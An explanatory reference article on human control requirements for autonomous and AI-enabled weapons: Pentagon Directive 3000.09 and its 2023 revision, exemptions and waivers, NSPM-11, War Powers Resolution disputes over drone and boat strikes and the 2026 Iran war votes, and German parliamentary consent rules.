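# Human control requirements and executive discretion over lethal military AI

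## What human control, exemptions and waivers mean

A human control requirement is a rule that a person must decide on, supervise or answer for a use of force when a weapon relies on software to find or attack its targets. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since 2025) issued the first national policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. States have discussed common rules since 2014 under a United Nations treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Human control requirements differ in how strict they are and in how much they leave to executive discretion, meaning the freedom of a president, minister or defence official to decide without a legislature's consent.

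### Weapons and targeting software

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The definition depends on what the operator does, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that it has little to do with technological sophistication. Horowitz's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) gives the example of the US Navy's Phalanx, a large Gatling gun that entered service in 1980 and protects ships from missiles and aircraft. An operator normally controls it directly. When more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator can switch on an automatic mode, which engages them faster than a human could.

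A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets or target groups that a human has selected. A typical example is a guided missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot has chosen. Software can still find and track possible targets, time the shot and steer the missile, so long as the operator chooses the target. Under the glossary of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the revised text of Directive 3000.09, an operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a target group, but not a model of tank. A missile sent against one column of tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, while a missile sent to destroy any tank of a given model in a valley is autonomous, even if the two missiles are physically identical.

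The 2023 text shortens the 2012 text's "human operator" to "operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the change, and also that the new glossary defines an operator as a person, so the shorter term still excludes machines.

An AI decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a human approves the strike. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, used for intelligence and targeting, is the best-known American example. Such software fires nothing itself, and Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), two researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) object to this boundary. They argue that officials read the definition of an autonomous weapon as covering the drone or the munition, although the software that commands many drones can also choose targets and decide when to strike. They would extend the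 definition to any such software. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, would rather see an update than a rewrite, but agrees that people use the term without a shared meaning.

### In, on and out of the loop

Different terms are common in public debate. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot attack until that person has selected or approved the target. A person is "on the loop" if the weapon attacks by itself while that person watches and can stop it. A person is "out of the loop" if the weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

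The Congressional Research Service matches these phrases to semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. The match is slightly loose because the Pentagon's glossary counts supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon. The operator can override them but is not needed for them to fire. *Regulating autonomous weapons*, an Australian commentary in The Strategist, gives the Patriot air-defence system as a clear example of a human in the loop. According to the commentary, a Patriot can select a target but cannot engage it until a person presses a "Confirm" button.

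Other cases are less clear. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft on radar and releases the missile, which flies to a set volume of space, turns on its own radar and calculates how to intercept. Whether a human is in the loop depends on whether the loop includes the decision to launch or only the missile's guidance after launch. The same equipment can also move between categories. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites the lawyer Brian Cox's description of a system that can run with a human in, on or out of the loop, as its operator prefers.

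Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that revised the directive, would drop the phrases for autonomous weapons. He writes that the directive does not require a human in the loop and that the drafters left the words out on purpose. Senior defence leaders sometimes speak as though the directive did require one, which would be a stricter rule than the actual one.

### Where a person can decide

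It is more precise to ask at which moments a person makes a choice. There are four main ones.

Long before any attack, commanders and lawyers write the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may fire and at whom, and engineers build targeting criteria into the software. The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* calls this work a "policy loop", separate from the "firing loop" in which the weapon carries out the rules. A commander then chooses the area and period in which a weapon may operate. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon must finish its engagement within limits of time and place that fit the commander's intentions, or else break off or get further input from the operator. A person may later approve the particular target, as the Patriot's operator does. Finally, a person may be able to abort an attack that has begun.

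A weapon can involve a human at some of these moments but not others. Horowitz imagines a future air-to-air missile for places where the enemy jams communications. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile. The missile then searches for a target with a computer-vision program, and nobody can overrule it. In Horowitz's view, the human judgment lies in the decisions to authorise and to launch, as it does with existing radar-guided missiles, and the only difference is a more capable seeker.

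That argument is strongest where the commander can foresee what the weapon will meet. An order to attack bombers over an active war zone decides most of the important questions in advance. An autonomous tank would face far more varied situations and targets, and Horowitz himself expects that it would need much more human oversight and a narrower mission. In less predictable settings, the commander's early decision controls less of what the weapon does, so human control depends more on whether someone can approve the target or call off the attack.

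### Who can change the rule

How easily a government can change a rule depends on the rule's form. The table lists the forms from the one that needs the most agreement to the one that needs the least, using American procedure for the domestic ones.

| Instrument | Who can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The member states, by agreement | The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons |
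| Constitution | Normally two-thirds of both houses of Congress, then three-quarters of the states | Congress's power to declare war |
| Statute | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy law |
| Executive order or presidential memorandum | The president | A memorandum on AI in national security |
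| Department directive | The department's leaders, subject to the president's orders | Directive 3000.09 |
| Contract term | The two parties | A company's limits on military use of its AI model |

This ranking differs from the ranking by legal force, because American courts put the Constitution above any treaty. A treaty is also easier to leave than to amend, and US presidents have withdrawn from several without a vote in Congress.

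The lower rows can change quickly. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which needed no vote. It rescinded National Security Memorandum-25, the previous administration's policy on the same subject, and gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue an update to Directive 3000.09, with a review every year after that.

Another weakness of a directive as a restraint is that the department it binds can rewrite it. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 version, which cancelled the 2012 one. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, reported that the new text freed an additional class of weapons from senior review, the approval by top Pentagon officials that certain autonomous weapons need. The class covers supervised autonomous weapons that defend unmanned vehicles, provided they target equipment and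 not people. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme, called the new version "a clarification, not a major change", which somewhat understates the difference. Since the FY2024 NDAA, the Secretary of Defense has had to notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive. The committees receive an explanation, but that provision gives them no power to refuse the change.

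Internal rules also depend on the department to follow them. An October 2026 review by a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon weapons and other AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

Contract terms offer the least protection, because a government that dislikes them can pressure the supplier or switch to another. Arms Control Today reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026. Anthropic had refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

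Legislators can make a rule more durable by putting it in statute. In June 2026 Senators Coons and Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill that would add requirements for reviewing autonomous weapons to title 10 of the United States Code, which governs the armed forces. If the bill became law, the Pentagon could no longer remove those requirements by reissuing a directive.

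### Four questions about any rule

A statute can still leave wide discretion if it contains a generous escape clause, and a directive can be strict while it lasts. So the content of a rule needs examining along with its form. Four questions cover most of it:

- What does the rule require?
- What does it exempt?
- Who may waive it, and on what test?
- Whom must they tell?

NSPM-11 contains an example of a waiver, although it concerns companies and not weapons. The White House requires certain agency heads, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policy. Part of that policy is that no company should be able to block or disable an AI system on which American forces depend. The provision exempts no class of company, but agency heads may set up a process for exceptions where a relationship is "necessary to responsibly steward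 United States national security". Each exception can last no longer than a year. Agency heads must report each one in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days, but the provision does not require them to report it to Congress.

The waiver in Directive 3000.09 is looser in several respects. Four senior officials can request one, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense, whose office approved the directive in 2023, decides whether to grant it. The test is "urgent military need", which the directive does not define. The directive also sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require anyone to report it, though according to the Congressional Research Service, the FY2026 NDAA requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. A waiver lifts only the senior review, so the Pentagon must still test the weapon and review its legality. Even so, on paper a Pentagon official faces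 a deadline when seeking to keep a disfavoured software supplier but not when seeking to skip the senior review of an autonomous weapon.

### Three sources of discretion

A waiver is a decision to set a requirement aside in a particular case, while the rule continues to apply to everything else. Someone has to request it and someone has to grant it. Because this is a distinct act by an identifiable official, a legislature can demand to be told about it and later ask whether the need was as urgent as the official believed.

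An exemption leaves out a class of weapons from the start. The rule's drafters make the main choice, which also covers weapons that nobody has designed yet. Phalanx, for example, is a supervised defensive weapon, so it needs no senior review and therefore no waiver. An official must still decide that a given weapon belongs to the exempt class. The Department of Defense provides for a written record of that decision, but the directive does not require anyone to send the record to Congress. Definitions can have the same effect as exemptions. If targeting software is not a weapon system, the directive's requirements do not apply to it, however much it influences the choice of whom to strike.

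Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a vague standard whose effect depends on how officials interpret it. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon and the setting. There is a reasonable case for this flexibility, since a ship's crew under attack from many missiles at once cannot give each target the attention that a planned strike on a building allows. But an official who considers the level of judgment appropriate does not need a waiver, and outsiders have little to check that opinion against.

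International texts have the same difficulty. States in the weapons convention talks have endorsed the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, observe that the consensus ends there. Even supporters of "meaningful human control", the stricter standard that many campaigners and states want, have not agreed on what it requires.

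These differences affect what a legislature can learn from a duty to report waivers. Suppose the Pentagon fields a supervised weapon that guards a robot vehicle by shooting at incoming drones. Without the exemption added in 2023, the weapon would need either approval from three senior officials or a waiver, which the FY2026 law would require the Pentagon to report to Congress. The exemption lets the weapon go through the ordinary procurement process instead, so there is no waiver to report.

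## Remote weapons and votes on the use of force, 2011 to 2026

A human control requirement governs how armed forces use a weapon once a government has decided to fight. Legislatures have older powers over the decision to fight. They can authorise or refuse force, grant or withhold money, require reports and question officials at hearings. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and fund the armed forces, and makes the president their commander in chief.

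These powers are unequal in practice. Members can hold a hearing without the president's agreement, but a hearing can't stop the use of force. Cutting off money normally requires a statute, which the president can veto. Refusing new money is easier because a minority can do it. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* noted in May 2026 that an extra spending bill for the Iran war would need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and that 47 senators had already voted to end the war. But refusing new money works slowly, because forces can fight for some time with the weapons and funds they already have.

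### The 60-day clock

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution, a statute, in November 1973 over President Nixon's veto, after the American war in Vietnam. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution*, the president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, and must report to it within 48 hours of doing so. Under the text on govinfo, the federal government's publishing service, the president must end the operation within 60 days after the report arrives or falls due, whichever is earlier, unless Congress has declared war or specifically authorised the operation. The president can take up to 30 more days if the troops need the time to withdraw safely.

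Section 5(c) of the law also allows both houses of Congress to order forces out of an unauthorised operation at any time by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. In 1983, however, the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot bind the executive by a measure that is not presented to the president, and many lawyers now regard section 5(c) as unconstitutional. The alternative is a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so a president who starts a war without Congress can continue it with the support of just over a third of either house.

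That leaves the 60-day clock as the main restraint, and it depends on the meaning of "hostilities", which the statute does not define. A House committee said in 1973 that it had chosen the word because it was broader than "armed conflict", and that it covered "a state of confrontation in which no shots have been fired" if there was a clear danger of fighting. In 1975, government lawyers told Congress that they took the word to mean a situation in which American units were "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces".

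Just Security gives more weight to the committee's view because the committee wrote before Congress passed the law, while the lawyers served an executive branch that had tried to veto it. But Senator Jacob Javits, one of the law's principal sponsors, conceded at a hearing that the term was vague and said the president would make the decision. The difference matters for remote weapons because an "exchange" of fire needs two sides shooting, so the 1975 reading can exclude an attack when the target cannot shoot back.

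### Libya, 2011

In March 2011 American forces joined an air campaign in Libya, under a United Nations mandate to protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's government. President Obama reported to Congress within 48 hours, and on April 4 the United States handed command to NATO. American strikes, some of them by Predator drones, continued past the 60th day, May 20, without authorisation from Congress.

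The administration argued that the operation no longer amounted to hostilities, and did not challenge the deadline's constitutionality. Koh (2011), then the State Department's legal adviser, explained the reasoning to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in *Libya and War Powers*. He argued that American forces had only a supporting role in a NATO mission, and that they had suffered no casualties and faced no significant threat of them. With no ground troops present, there was little risk of escalation. The military means were modest, mostly refuelling and intelligence, along with attacks on air defences and "limited strikes by Predator unmanned aerial vehicles against discrete targets". Koh told the senators that the legal conclusion might have been different if any of these elements had been missing.

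Earlier presidents had interpreted "hostilities" even more narrowly, with soldiers on the ground. Koh noted that the Reagan administration denied there were hostilities in Lebanon in 1983, although attackers had killed four marines and wounded dozens. Drones later made the narrow reading easier to defend, because an administration could point to air strikes that put no American crew in danger.

In *Libya and War Powers*, a statement to the same hearing, the constitutional scholar Fisher (2011) objected that under the argument, a country with superior weapons could bomb from 30,000 feet, launch cruise missiles from ships and send armed drones without engaging in hostilities, so long as few of its own people died. Fisher quoted Senator Richard Durbin, who said that "hostilities by remote control are still hostilities." Nixon's bombing of Cambodia, one of the reasons for the 1973 law, had also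 involved no ground troops and few American losses, yet people at the time understood it as hostilities.

Fisher also pointed out that the Pentagon was giving troops who flew over Libya or served near its coast an extra $225 a month for "imminent danger". Koh reasonably replied that troops in Greece and Jordan received similar pay and nobody thought they were in hostilities.

In written replies to a question from Senator Richard Lugar, Koh (2011), in *Questions for the Record*, accepted that American forces were in an armed conflict in Libya for purposes of international law. If "hostilities" is a broader term than "armed conflict", as the House committee had written, those forces seem to have been in hostilities too. Koh replied that the committee had never made clear what either term meant. The law professor Robert Chesney (2011), in *Koh's Written Testimony on the WPR*, described Koh as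 "struggling" with this objection but thought he had arguably defeated another.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice normally binds other departments, did not agree that there were no hostilities. According to Fisher, Obama turned instead to Koh and the White House counsel for support. In Congress, leaders of both parties said that the president was within the law. Senator John Kerry, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, said that no American was being shot at, but his committee then approved a text stating that the operations, including drone strikes, were hostilities.

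### Drone campaigns and the boat strikes

Presidents did not need Koh's argument for most American drone campaigns of this period. Days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress authorised force against those responsible, and successive presidents relied on that statute for strikes on al-Qaeda and groups they linked to it. The 60-day clock does not run against an operation that Congress has authorised, even if members voted many years earlier and with other places in mind.

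Presidents without an authorisation could treat a campaign as a series of separate incidents. Just Security traces this method to the Reagan administration's clashes with Iran in 1987 and 1988. The Obama administration filed near-weekly reports on its strikes against the Islamic State in August and September 2014, before deciding that the 2001 statute covered them. From October 2023, the Biden administration reported each round of its strikes on Iran-backed militias separately. Each report implied that the previous hostilities had ended and that a new 60-day period had begun. Remote strikes are easier to treat this way because there may be no troops on the ground whose presence would show that the operation was continuing.

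The Trump administration went further in 2025. On September 2, American forces attacked a boat that they said was carrying drugs, and two days later the president reported the strike to Congress. As the 60-day limit approached, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, T. Elliot Gaiser, told a small group of lawmakers that the strikes could continue without their approval, the Daily Herald reported. An unnamed senior official told the Washington Examiner that the law applies to "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way" (*Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements*). Drones launched from ships carried out most of the strikes, and the ships were too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any American.

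Few of the factors Koh had combined still applied. The United States was leading this campaign itself, without a United Nations mandate or a NATO mission to support. The argument now relied almost entirely on the safety of American personnel, which had been one consideration among several in 2011.

Just Security objects that the administration contradicted itself. The September 2 strike did not deploy combat troops to another country, so the only apparent reason to report it was that it counted as hostilities. The same kind of attack on the same kind of target could hardly have stopped being hostilities by November. The administration might reply that it reported the strike out of caution, since presidents often describe their reports as merely "consistent with" the 1973 law. That would justify the report, but it would not explain why a one-sided attack falls outside the law.

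Other lawyers questioned the process. Waxman, a former Defense Department official who tends to trust the military, told Defense One (2025) that he could not in this case because of how its leaders had treated legal advice. The administration had still not published its legal opinion on the boat strikes when Just Security examined its later legal case for the attack on Venezuela. The administration had a stronger case on the separate constitutional question, as an early analysis in Just Security found that the first strike was probably too small to count as a "war" that only Congress could declare.

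The boat-strike argument depends on how far Americans are from their target, not on whether a person or a computer picks it. On this reasoning, a drone whose operator approves every shot can meet the strictest human control requirement and still never start the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock. An autonomous weapon launched from the same ship wouldn't start it either. Rules on human control and votes on the use of force are therefore separate protections, and a government can satisfy the first while avoiding the second.

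Congress has partly closed the information gap. Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, describes a 2023 amendment that requires a report after any incident in which American forces take part in an attack or hostilities that Congress has not authorised, unless the 1973 law already requires one. This report does not start a 60-day clock.

### Votes on the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Trump reported to Congress on March 2, which made May 1 the deadline. That day he told Congress that the hostilities had "terminated" with a ceasefire on April 7. The dispute was about whether the fighting had ended and had little to do with how American forces chose their targets, including any use of AI.

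The claim was hard to reconcile with events. The US Navy had been blockading Iranian ports since April 13, and on April 19 a destroyer disabled an Iranian-flagged ship, which marines then seized. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that by May 5 Iran had attacked American forces more than ten times since the ceasefire. Anderson notes that the law also covers situations where hostilities are imminent, and Trump was still threatening to resume the war. If the administration regarded these clashes as new incidents, it should have filed new reports, but it had not publicly done so. In a letter posted by the US Senate (2026), a group of senators asked the administration to release the legal opinion behind the claim.

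By then both houses were moving against the war. On May 19 the Senate voted to take a joint resolution out of committee. Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, considered this first step an important threshold. On June 3 the House passed a concurrent resolution on its third attempt, Legis1 reported, and the Senate agreed to it on June 23. The resolution, *H. Con. Res. 86* (US Congress, 2026), directed the president to remove American forces from hostilities against Iran, with a conditional exception for forces needed to defend the United States or its partners from imminent attack.

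Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, described the vote as the first time both chambers had passed a resolution directing a president to withdraw from hostilities. But DeCamp (2026), in *In Historic First, Congress Passes Concurrent War Powers Resolution*, noted that in 2019 both houses passed a joint resolution to end American support for the Saudi war in Yemen, which Trump vetoed. The Iran measure was the first concurrent resolution of this kind.

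Trump called the vote "meaningless", and the fighting later resumed. In July the House passed another resolution, but the Senate rejected a similar one, according to Newsday's *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026). Two more attempts failed in the Senate in the autumn, according to DeCamp's *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution* (2026) and The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers*.

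| Date in 2026 | Vote | For | Against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 19 | Senate, to take a joint resolution out of committee | 50 | 47 | Anderson |
| June 3 | House, H. Con. Res. 86 | 215 | 208 | Legis1 |
| June 23 | Senate, H. Con. Res. 86 | 50 | 48 | Zengerle |
| July 23 | House, a further resolution | 214 | 208 | Newsday |
| July 23 | Senate, a similar resolution | 47 | 49 | Newsday |
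| September 24 | Senate, a further resolution | 49 | 50 | DeCamp |
| November 19 | Senate, a resolution the House had passed | 48 | 51 | The Jerusalem Post |

Support in the Senate stayed between 47 and 50 votes, so attendance mattered about as much as persuasion. Two Republicans missed the June vote. If both had voted against the resolution, the count would have been 50 to 50, and Vice President Vance could have broken the tie, as he did to defeat a resolution on Venezuela.

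The White House maintained that the June resolution had no legal force because it had never gone to the president. Some House members wanted a court to decide. In July, DeCamp (2026) reported in *Rep. Massie Joins Democrats in Attempt To Sue White House* that Thomas Massie, a Republican, had joined Democrats in an effort to sue. The advocacy group NIAC Action filed its own suit in September to have the war declared unconstitutional, according to Hurowitz (2026) in *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War*.

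Judges have avoided such cases for half a century, often reasoning that only a few members of Congress, not Congress as an institution, had opposed the president. The June resolution weakens that argument, but plaintiffs must still show that the war has injured them personally. Anderson thinks service members have the clearest claim, because courts during the Vietnam War regularly let soldiers facing deployment challenge the war's legality. A campaign fought mainly with remote or autonomous weapons would leave fewer soldiers facing deployment, so fewer people could bring a case.

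The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of the Congress that meets in January 2027. Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, expects them to remain well short of the votes to override a veto. They will also need Republican help to overcome a filibuster, the Senate procedure that lets a minority block most bills. He thinks they will have to wait for legislation that gives them leverage over the president.

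### Public support when no soldiers are at risk

One concern about remote weapons is that voters restrain their leaders because war kills their own country's soldiers, and would stop doing so if those soldiers were not at risk. An ordinary opinion poll cannot test this idea. In May 2015 the Pew Research Center surveyed 2,002 American adults and found that 58 per cent approved of drone strikes on extremists in countries such as Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, while 35 per cent disapproved. Pew did not ask about the same strikes by piloted aircraft or ground troops, so the survey cannot show how much of the approval came from the absence of risk to American forces. Nearly half of the respondents were also very concerned about the danger to civilians, which remote weapons do not remove.

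In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read descriptions of a military mission that differ in only one respect, such as whether drones or soldiers will carry it out. The difference in average support between the groups measures the effect of that change. James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke ran a series of these experiments with Americans for *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018). They found that drones affected support for military action, but not in a simple or uniform way.

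For *Drafting Support for War* (2011), Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky ran an experiment that varied how the army recruited its soldiers. People supported a war less if it involved conscription, which the two researchers attributed largely to self-interest. The finding fits the idea that personal risk restrains voters, but an all-volunteer force has already removed that risk for most families. Moving from piloted drones to autonomous weapons may change opinion much less than conscription does, since both weapons keep the attacker's own forces out of reach.

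None of this research measures how legislators behave. Members of Congress receive briefings that survey participants do not, and they answer to party leaders and donors as well as voters. The Iran war suggests that votes in Congress can track public opinion only loosely. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Zengerle cites, only one in four Americans thought the war was worth its costs. Eighteen American service members had died by late July. After midterm defeats that The Jerusalem Post linked largely to frustration with the war, only three Republican senators voted to end it. Many voters were also angry about fuel and food prices, which would rise in a war of this kind whether or not its weapons were crewed.

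### Parliamentary consent in Germany

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in July 1994 that the government needs the consent of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, to send armed forces into action, and must normally obtain it beforehand. Under the Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005, the government submits a request that states the mission, the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of soldiers, their capabilities, the planned duration and the cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it, and it can withdraw its consent later. In an emergency, the government may deploy forces first and request consent afterwards.

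Under the Act, a deployment occurs when German soldiers are involved in an armed operation or are expected to be. Read literally, that definition might not cover an autonomous weapon sent across a border without troops, in which case sending it would not require consent.

A 2008 judgment of the court strongly supports the opposite view. The court held that the government should have asked for parliament's consent before German crew members served on NATO radar aircraft over Turkey during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It reasoned that soldiers who supply information for the use of weapons, or who can order their use, are involved in an armed operation even if they carry no weapon themselves. A soldier who launches an autonomous weapon from a base in Germany would seem to fit that description. The judges added that doubtful cases should be resolved in parliament's favour. The government would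 therefore probably need consent however safe the soldier was, whereas safety is the deciding point in the American boat-strike argument.

The German procedure would still fit such weapons imperfectly. Members can judge the size of an infantry mission fairly well from a ceiling on the number of soldiers, but they can learn little from it about a mission in which a small crew can launch hundreds of drones. Speed is a greater difficulty, because an autonomous strike could be over within hours. In 2015 the court considered a 2011 evacuation from Libya, which the air force had completed before the Bundestag could vote. It held that when an emergency operation has already ended, the government must inform parliament promptly and fully but need not seek approval afterward. If an autonomous strike ended before a vote and the emergency was genuine, the Bundestag would therefore get only a report,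 although the court reserved the right to review for itself whether the emergency had existed.

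## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2023

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs how much of an attack its forces may leave to software, which neither the War Powers Resolution nor the German law on deployments covers. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first version in November 2012. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, led the group that drafted it. The January 2023 rewrite lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24. Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that the timing was bureaucratic. The department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, Breaking Defense reported.

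Neither version of the directive bans any weapon. Lawfare, a national security publication, has called the belief that it does a widespread misperception, even inside the Defense Department. Scharre told Breaking Defense (*Fear & Loathing In AI*, 2019) that the policy is "not a red light" but a stop sign, where officials stop, look at the situation and may then proceed.

### The standard of human judgment

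Under both versions of the directive, engineers must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to leave the people who command and operate them "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither version defines "appropriate". A separate paragraph on conduct requires people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war and their rules of engagement.

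The fullest official explanation is the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the weapons convention talks. It calls "appropriate" a flexible term and adds that less human involvement may sometimes be more appropriate. Its examples are three air-defence systems, Phalanx, Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, which can hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner. The paper predicts more such cases as engineers improve autonomous functions.

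The American position also distinguishes judgment over the use of force from control over the weapon. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever the software recommends a strike has full control of the weapon but exercises little judgment. Losing control can also serve a pilot's intentions, as when an Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and returns control once the danger has passed.

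The button example shows that control does not guarantee judgment, but not that people can exercise judgment without control. The aircraft example is also an easy case, because every pilot wants to avoid the ground. A commander's intentions about whom to attack depend on circumstances and are much harder to write into software beforehand.

The paper gives two ways to settle in advance what an autonomous weapon can hit. A commander could confine the weapon to an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex, much as artillery targets an area of land. Or engineers could build it to react only to a signal that civilians do not produce, such as the emissions of a military radar. The paper accepts that circumstances can change after the target is authorised. For example, an attack could count as "unintended" if the two sides had agreed a ceasefire in the meantime.

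The directive deals with that risk by limiting each engagement. The 2012 version limited only its duration, and the 2023 version added geography and other operational constraints. In *NOTEWORTHY*, a line-by-line commentary, Scharre (2023) concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But the directive sets no maximum for either. The limits need only match what the commander and operator intend, so a commander with broad intentions can set broad limits.

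In the international talks, the United States has consistently opposed any fixed threshold of human control, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

### Which weapons need the senior review

Every American weapon goes through testing, legal review and the ordinary procurement process. An autonomous weapon also needs the senior review unless it belongs to an exempt class. The table compares the exemptions in the 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive.

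| Class of weapon | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Exempt, but one on an uncrewed vehicle must not choose new targets if it loses communications | Exempt if no mode of operation is meant to be autonomous |
| Supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks | Exempt if they do not select humans as targets | Exempt if they target only equipment; the weapon can be away from the place it defends |
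| Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels | Not exempt | Exempt if they target only equipment |
| Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers | Exempt | Exempt |

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, or unexploded ordnance. The 2023 version also excludes systems that are not weapon systems. The directive binds only the Defense Department, so it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has run its own armed drone campaigns.

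The 2023 changes to the defensive exemptions are larger than they look. In 2012 a supervised weapon had to sit on the base or vehicle it defended, so people nearby could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Since 2023 the supervisor can be elsewhere, connected by a network. Breaking Defense notes that if the network fails and nobody is on site, the weapon may still fire. That could save lives if an enemy jams the network before a missile attack, but people could die if the software makes a mistake, as it did in Patriot launchers in 2003. The glossary defines a supervised weapon as one designed to let operators stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, but the exemption has no rule for what the weapon must do when operators cannot reach it.

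The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is even looser because, as Scharre notes, it does not require the weapon to be intercepting a sudden or massed attack. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". On his reading, a robot dog with a cannon could wander near an enemy tank formation and fight it without senior approval, even though the tanks would have people inside. This stretches the word, and a human would still have to supervise the robot, but the exemption does not require the enemy to shoot first.

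The 2023 version is stricter in other respects. A weapon with an autonomous mode now needs the review even if crews normally use it in a semi-autonomous mode, unless another exemption covers it. An approved weapon also needs new approval if the Pentagon substantially changes its algorithms, missions, operating environment or targets, or expects substantially different enemy countermeasures. Scharre considers this addition particularly important. Without it, officials could approve a weapon for a narrow purpose and later expand its use through software updates.

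### What the reviewers must verify

The military service or agency that wants the weapon submits it for review to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Formal development starts at a procurement decision called Milestone B for the largest programmes, and after a preliminary design review for others. Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments.

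Laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments need no senior approval. Horowitz stressed in 2023 that the policy does not cover science and technology work, and Breaking Defense observed that even the most advanced American programmes were still at that stage.

Three officials must approve at each stage, and all three are responsible for the whole list of checks.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
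|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it in the planned use | Equipment, doctrine and training have demonstrated it |
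| Time and place | The weapon will keep to the commander's limits, or else break off or ask the operator | No separate check |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate check |
| Failures and tampering | The design minimises them | Safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
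| Operators | No separate check | Training is adequate, and the controls are easy to understand |
| The Pentagon's AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | The weapon's use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The 2012 procedure was similar, but its panel had the same three members at both stages: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The panel now changes between stages because the Pentagon split the acquisition post in two in 2018. The checks on non-targets and on fast reprogramming are new. Scharre welcomes the check on non-targets because much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they will attack something other than the intended target.

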